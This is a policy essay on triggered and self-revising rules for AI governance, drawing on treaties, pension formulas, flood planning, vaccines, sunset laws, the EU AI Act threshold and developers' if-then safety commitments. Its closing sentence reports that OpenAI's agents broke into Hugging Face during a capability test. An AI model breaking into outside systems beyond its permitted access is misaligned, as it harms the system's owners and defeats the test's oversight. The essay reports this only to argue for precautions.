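By the table's criteria, the British and American institutes are advisers, though unusually well-equipped ones. A short law could give the British institute the right to test models, require it to publish its findings and set a deadline for ministers to respond. That would be quicker than creating a new body, because the institute already has staff. The Climate Change Committee began work in shadow form months before Parliament passed the Act, and published its first major advice five days after the Act became law.

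The committee's timetable would need to change, though. Ministers have nearly four months to answer its June report, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in that time at the rate Faisal reported in November.

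## Rules built to be revised or triggered by events

A government that needs four months to answer a report could settle its answer before the report arrives. Legislators and negotiators do the slow work of bargaining in advance when they authorize someone to tighten a rule without starting the process again, set a date on which the rule lapses, or name a trigger for a prepared action.

A trigger works only if somebody can measure the condition that sets it off, and if it goes off early enough for people to respond before the harm occurs. A flood gauge that gives one hour's warning is too late for a town that needs two hours to evacuate. A trigger must also be hard to switch off, since it will usually go off when the people in charge don't want it to.

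### Treaties that skip ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1999. It also gave its members a way to tighten that limit, called an *adjustment*:

1. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years.
2. A government proposes a new limit, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it, as the text of the *Montreal Protocol* requires.
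3. The members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote with extra conditions.
4. The UN notifies every member, and six months later the new limit binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

In 1990 the members replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Controlling a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which each country has to ratify. Governments adopted both kinds of change at several meetings, and UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* lists the years they took effect.

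| Agreed | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
| 1992 | 1993 | 1994 |
| 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |

In practice the gap is longer than a year, because an amendment binds only the countries that have ratified it, and it took until 2014 for every member to ratify the first four. Adjustments bind all members at once. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that one batch was agreed on 7 December 1995 and took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months later.

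The ozone layer is recovering. At its worst, the 2025 Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, a deficit more than a quarter smaller than the 1990–2010 average, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). A single year's reading can mislead, because the hole was worse in 2026 due to the weather while the long-term recovery stayed on track, according to the American agency NOAA (2026). Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery, so a quantity that is measurable when a treaty is signed may not stay measurable.

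The limits also miss some sources. They exempt chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and leaks of these chemicals, together with spacecraft debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

Shipping law goes further and counts silence as consent. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used to need two thirds of a treaty's members to accept each amendment. Between 1966 and 1973 it adopted six sets of amendments to its main safety treaty, and none took effect. Under the replacement, *tacit acceptance*, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or the objecting members own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO's *Conventions* puts the usual wait at 18 to 24 months. A rule requiring ships to report containers lost overboard,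 agreed in spring 2024, took effect this way on 1 January 2026.

The procedure has just failed in its hardest case. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft that would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. They planned to adopt it that October, and tacit acceptance would have brought it into force in late 2027. The United States campaigned against it over the summer, and at the October meeting some governments proposed that each country should have to accept the rules explicitly. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the draft had fixed dates starting straight after the tacit period, so with explicit acceptance some duties might have fallen due before the rules were in force. Members never voted on the proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year and won by 57 votes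 to 49.

Negotiators at the UN shipping talks met again this week and put off the decision on climate regulations a second time. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that they instead approved a weaker outline, with measures starting in 2029 at the earliest.

Tacit acceptance removes the delay after governments agree, but it doesn't help them reach agreement. It had worked for fifty years on lifeboats and fuel standards, but when a rule involved billions of dollars a year, opponents attacked the procedure as well as the rule. An AI treaty could probably use tacit acceptance to update a definition of "serious incident" or a list of required tests, but it would be a weak way to impose a new limit on the largest developers.

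### Pensions that adjust themselves

Sweden's state pension has run on a formula since its reform around 2000. Workers and employers pay a fixed share of earnings, and the pension rights that workers build up normally grow with average wages. Each year the pension agency divides the system's assets (its reserve funds plus an estimate of the value of future contributions) by its liabilities. If the ratio is below 1, rights grow more slowly until assets and liabilities balance again. For example, if average wages rise by 3% and the ratio is 0.98, rights grow by 0.9%. Pensions already being paid rise by 1.6 points less than rights each year, so in this case they would fall by about two thirds of a percent.

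The brake first engaged after the reserve funds lost about a fifth of their value in the 2008 financial crisis. Under the original formula the ratio would have been about 0.967, but in 2009 parliament switched to a three-year average of the funds' value, which raised it to 0.983. Pensions still fell by 3% in 2010, an election year, and by a further 4.3% in 2011, while the government cut pensioners' taxes to offset part of the loss. The formula later let pensions catch up, and the episode ended in 2018. By then parliament had changed the formula again, so that only a third of any shortfall counts at once.

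Politicians adjusted the rule but kept it, and pensioners took a cut that few governments would have dared to vote for. It probably helped that the parties that designed the system had a standing agreement to change it only together, which left no large party free to campaign against it.

The formula also works without a forecast of AI. If AI put many people out of work, contributions would fall, the ratio would fall within a year or two, and pensions would adjust. This protects the system's finances, but pensioners bear the whole adjustment because the contribution rate is fixed.

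Canada's version pushes politicians to decide by setting a default that is meant to anger both workers and pensioners. Every three years the chief actuary estimates the lowest steady contribution rate that would keep the Canada Pension Plan sound. If that rate is higher than the one in law, the federal and provincial finance ministers have to agree on what to do. If they can't, contributions rise by half of the gap over three years, up to a yearly limit, and pensions already being paid stop rising with inflation.

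Nobody knows whether Canada's provisions work, because they have never been triggered. Every actuarial report since their adoption in the late 1990s has put the necessary contribution rate below the legal one. The trigger also depends on a 75-year projection, which relies on guesses about wages and productivity, whereas Sweden's ratio mostly uses money that has already been received or lost.

### Deciding before the water rises

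The Thames Barrier, a set of steel gates across the river, has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s. Rising seas will eventually make it inadequate, but nobody can say in which decade. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, therefore sets out a sequence of decisions and a list of indicators to monitor, including sea level, surge height and how often the gates close.

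Suppose, to illustrate a decision point with invented heights, that the Barrier is adequate until the sea has risen by 70 centimetres, and that choosing, designing and building its successor takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, it will rise 30 centimetres during that work, so the government has to start once the rise reaches 40. At half that speed, the government can wait until 55. But if it waits until 55 and the sea then speeds up to 1 centimetre a year, the Barrier becomes inadequate after 15 years, 15 years before its successor is ready. Anybody using the trigger therefore has to watch the speed of the rise as well as its level.

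In the real plan, the government is to choose by about 2040 between improving the Barrier and building a new one further downstream, and the result is to be working by 2070. Meanwhile, planners keep land free for the new site. When the Environment Agency revised the plan in 2023, it found that the sea was rising faster than before and brought forward the raising of upstream riverside walls from 2065 to 2050. The system worked as it should, because planners responded to the faster rise without waiting for a flood.

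A single indicator would have worked less well. Engineers want the gates to close no more than about 50 times a year, to leave time for maintenance. In the winter of 2013–14 the gates closed 50 times, but 41 of those closures were mainly because heavy rain had swollen the river. A rule to build a new barrier after 50 closures would have been triggered for the wrong reason.

The Dutch government plans its whole delta in a similar way, under a law that took effect in 2012. Planners work out at what point each defence would stop being good enough, then map which measures could replace it and which early choices would rule others out. A Delta Commissioner oversees the programme, which has a protected fund of more than €1 billion a year, and a group of experts watches for signs that the assumptions are wrong. When research suggested that Antarctic ice might melt much faster than expected, the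 government set up a research programme on rapid sea-level rise instead of starting to build, which was sensible because the early warning left decades to act.

Neither country has yet had to make its most expensive choice, so the hard part of both plans is untested. Water planners also have a great advantage over AI regulators, because the sea rises by millimetres a year and nobody has a commercial reason to speed it up.

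### Approving a vaccine before the virus exists

Flu changes so quickly that a vaccine designed from scratch would always be out of date. Experts convened by the World Health Organization choose the strains for the next northern winter each February and for the next southern winter each September. Manufacturers swap the new strains into an already licensed vaccine, and regulators approve the change in weeks, usually without a new clinical trial. The first doses are ready about six months after the choice.

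European regulators extended the idea to pandemics. Before 2009, manufacturers developed vaccines using a stand-in strain of bird flu that wasn't spreading among people, and regulators approved everything in the application except the eventual pandemic strain. The WHO declared a swine flu pandemic on 11 June 2009. Manufacturers substituted the new strain in the approved vaccines, and the European Commission authorised the first two on 29 September, less than four months later.

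But approval was only part of the response time. In the United States, which used its ordinary strain-change procedure, the autumn wave peaked in late October, before most of the doses had arrived. One of the European vaccines, Pandemrix, turned out to cause narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in a small number of children and teenagers. A file based on a stand-in virus would not have revealed this, but an ordinary trial would probably have missed it too, because it would have been too small.

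The arrangement depends on the new thing closely resembling the old one. A regulator could use it for AI by agreeing in advance which tests an updated version of an approved model must pass. It would work poorly for a model with abilities its predecessors lacked, which is the case that worries people most. It better fits Amodei's suggestion that drug regulators decide in advance what evidence they would accept from AI, since they would be judging a familiar product by a new method.

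### Laws that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators who worry that an AI law will turn out badly can pass it for three years and then let it lapse. This answers part of the case for waiting to legislate, though companies don't get back what they have already spent on compliance.

An expiry date does not guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider a law. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, along with a related power, until all three lapsed in 2020. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in days in 1974, and successive versions lasted until a permanent law replaced them a quarter of a century later. MPs had to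 review the Coronavirus Act every six months. Their first review debate lasted 90 minutes, and they renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24.

Sometimes a law lapses although the problem it addresses remains. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

Texas has the best record with sunset laws. Since 1977 its state agencies have faced abolition, usually every twelve years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. A commission with its own permanent staff first studies each agency and recommends changes, and the legislature has closed more than 40 agencies outright. About three dozen states passed sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and roughly a third later repealed or suspended them, often because the reviews took more staff time than they seemed worth. An expiry date forces a vote, but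 reviewing the agency beforehand takes paid staff. An AI law that expires after three years would need people studying its effects from the first year, with access to the companies' internal information.

### Thresholds for governments

In an April 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND recommend that governments set reassessment triggers for AI. Their examples include AI becoming able to complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would mean that plans that assume slow progress need revising. Language models drafted most of the report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

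The first example is fairly easy to measure and close to being met. In November the best models succeeded half of the time on tasks that take a person about a week. At the recent rate of doubling, they would reach two weeks around March 2027. A government that then began writing a rule, and took the usual four years, would finish in 2031. Halstead's August forecast gives about a 65% chance that the Automated Coder will have arrived by then. The trigger would come late for starting new rules, but it might be adequate for reopening existing plans.

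The second would tell governments more, but nobody has defined "substantially automating", and the companies hold the data. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to build standard ways of monitoring this now, but admit that a company may not want to go first.

They also warn against letting such indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. They think nobody can commit to a response in advance, because thresholds are too hard to specify and the right response depends too much on circumstances. This is a fair objection to automatic action, since a law that restricted AI when it passed the bar exam would now look misguided. But without any commitment, a government that dislikes the response an indicator calls for can easily avoid it by deciding that the circumstances are special.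 A middle option is an automatic duty to respond, under which ministers would have, say, thirty days to publish a decision, even if they decided to do nothing.

Sarma and colleagues would wait for observable effects on jobs, such as layoffs and falling wages, before acting. They add that the tools for responding, such as retraining places and money for higher unemployment benefits, take years to set up and must be in place beforehand.

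Liu gives numerical thresholds for a similar trigger in warehouses. A review would start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one technology platform controlled more than half of a region's automated capacity. The review could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining that employers help to pay for, or a competition inquiry. Liu calls the thresholds illustrative and hasn't tested them.

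The triggers miss gradual cuts. A warehouse that cut the affected hours by 9% every year would never set off the first trigger, even though it would have cut them by 38% after five years. A cumulative threshold would fix that. The harder problem is that the trigger fires only after the hours are gone. The design therefore suits harms that money can repair later, if the money is ready. Liu would collect it in advance through funds that employers pay into, which would also make the response harder for a later government to cancel.

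The EU's AI Act already contains a working trigger. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and extra safety duties then apply. The developer knows the figure before training ends, so the Commission gets early warning, and the duties are already law. The Commission can change the threshold unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months, a procedure much like tacit acceptance. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods can produce a more capable model with less of it, so a threshold that nobody updates will eventually pick out the wrong models.

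### Promises that developers can rewrite

The leading developers have made *if-then commitments*, promising that if a model is found to have a dangerous ability, the company will put stated safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds of this kind.

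At least one trigger has worked as designed. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections its policy called for. OpenAI did much the same two months later.

But the companies that write these rules can also change them. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered some attacks by insiders. The change was small, and Anthropic published it. Anthropic's first policy called for tests at least every three months during continued training, and a 2024 revision extended the interval to six months. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable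 safeguards. In February 2026, in the third major version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back on its own when safeguards weren't ready, arguing that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones in the lead.

Some of these revisions were improvements, and nobody knew in 2023 how to write a good policy. Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit. Still, a rule that loosens when a competitor gets close is weakest when it is most needed. Sweden's parliament also changed its formula under pressure, but the change required a public vote and the support of several parties, and the cut still happened.

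Voluntary rules can be enforced. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), by the legal scholar Gary Marchant, gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals won't publish scientists who ignore the agreed standards. Marchant and a colleague examined 634 sets of voluntary AI rules and found that about two thirds had no public enforcement mechanism. Insurers, large customers or the auditors whom six companies have now promised to hire could enforce AI rules as the journals enforce stem cell standards.

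### Inspections that nobody has to ask for

Rules triggered by events depend heavily on who can trigger them, as arms control treaties show. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a *challenge inspection* of a member suspected of cheating at short notice, but in almost thirty years none has done so. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that states don't make formal accusations when the suspect has a powerful ally. For an AI treaty, they propose a network that constantly monitors electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing and automatically triggers an inspection when it detects an anomaly.

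Inspectors in such a system could arrive before a large training run ended, because these runs last for months. It would be harder to tell what was being trained, since a data centre's power use shows that it is busy but not whether it is training a medical model or a cyberweapon. The inspection protocols would also need continual rewriting because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the protocols for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997. A related proposal in War on the Rocks would have the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

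Andersson Sundén and colleagues did this work at a two-day online event run by Uppsala University. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), from the same event, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. One of the score's six components is how automatic the inspections are. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, with START I at 59 and New START at 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but political conditions explained the exceptions better than danger did. The team chose the weights of the components, and the score measures how strict a treaty is on paper, not whether it worked. The team expects AI agreements to include reporting duties and triggers long before they allow deep access to models.

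The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which scored 49, had the cleverest trigger. Normally, the Security Council would have to vote to bring back UN sanctions, and Russia or China could veto that. Under the deal, once a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even a trigger nobody can block depends on governments to carry out the result.

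### When capability jumps between tests

All of these designs assume that someone is monitoring when the threshold is crossed. The Environment Agency can read its gauges every day, but testing an AI model for dangerous abilities takes weeks, and companies do it at intervals. The warning therefore has to come early enough to allow for the gap between tests as well as the response time.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous in some respect once it can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. The figure is invented. The table shows how low the trigger has to be if the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as it did this autumn.

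| Response time | Gap between tests | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | About 930 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | About 350 hours |
| 1 year | 6 months | About 60 hours |
| 2 years | 6 months | About 6 hours |
| 4 years | 6 months | Under 4 minutes |

The best models can now do tasks of about 40 hours. An institution that can respond within a year could still set a useful trigger today, though it would go off in a couple of months. For an institution that takes two years, the moment passed earlier in 2026. The average American agency takes four years, so it would have needed to start in about 2023, when models could barely do a four-minute task.

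A sudden jump in capability leaves less time to respond than steady doubling does. Suppose an institution that takes a year to respond tests a model, and the result falls just below its 60-hour trigger. Before the next test, six months later, a new method quadruples the length of task models can complete, on top of the usual growth. The next result is about 800 hours. Fewer than five months then remain before the response is needed, so it arrives seven months late. Testing more often helps with ordinary growth but not much with a jump, because a single new model can cross several thresholds at once.

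It helps more if a company or regulator treats each new model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, because the safeguards are then in place however much the model has improved. Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4, applying stronger protections because it couldn't rule out the danger. The drawback is that many models that turn out to be harmless also get the precautions, and they keep them longer if good tests take months. The precautions would also have to start before testing does, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their capabilities.
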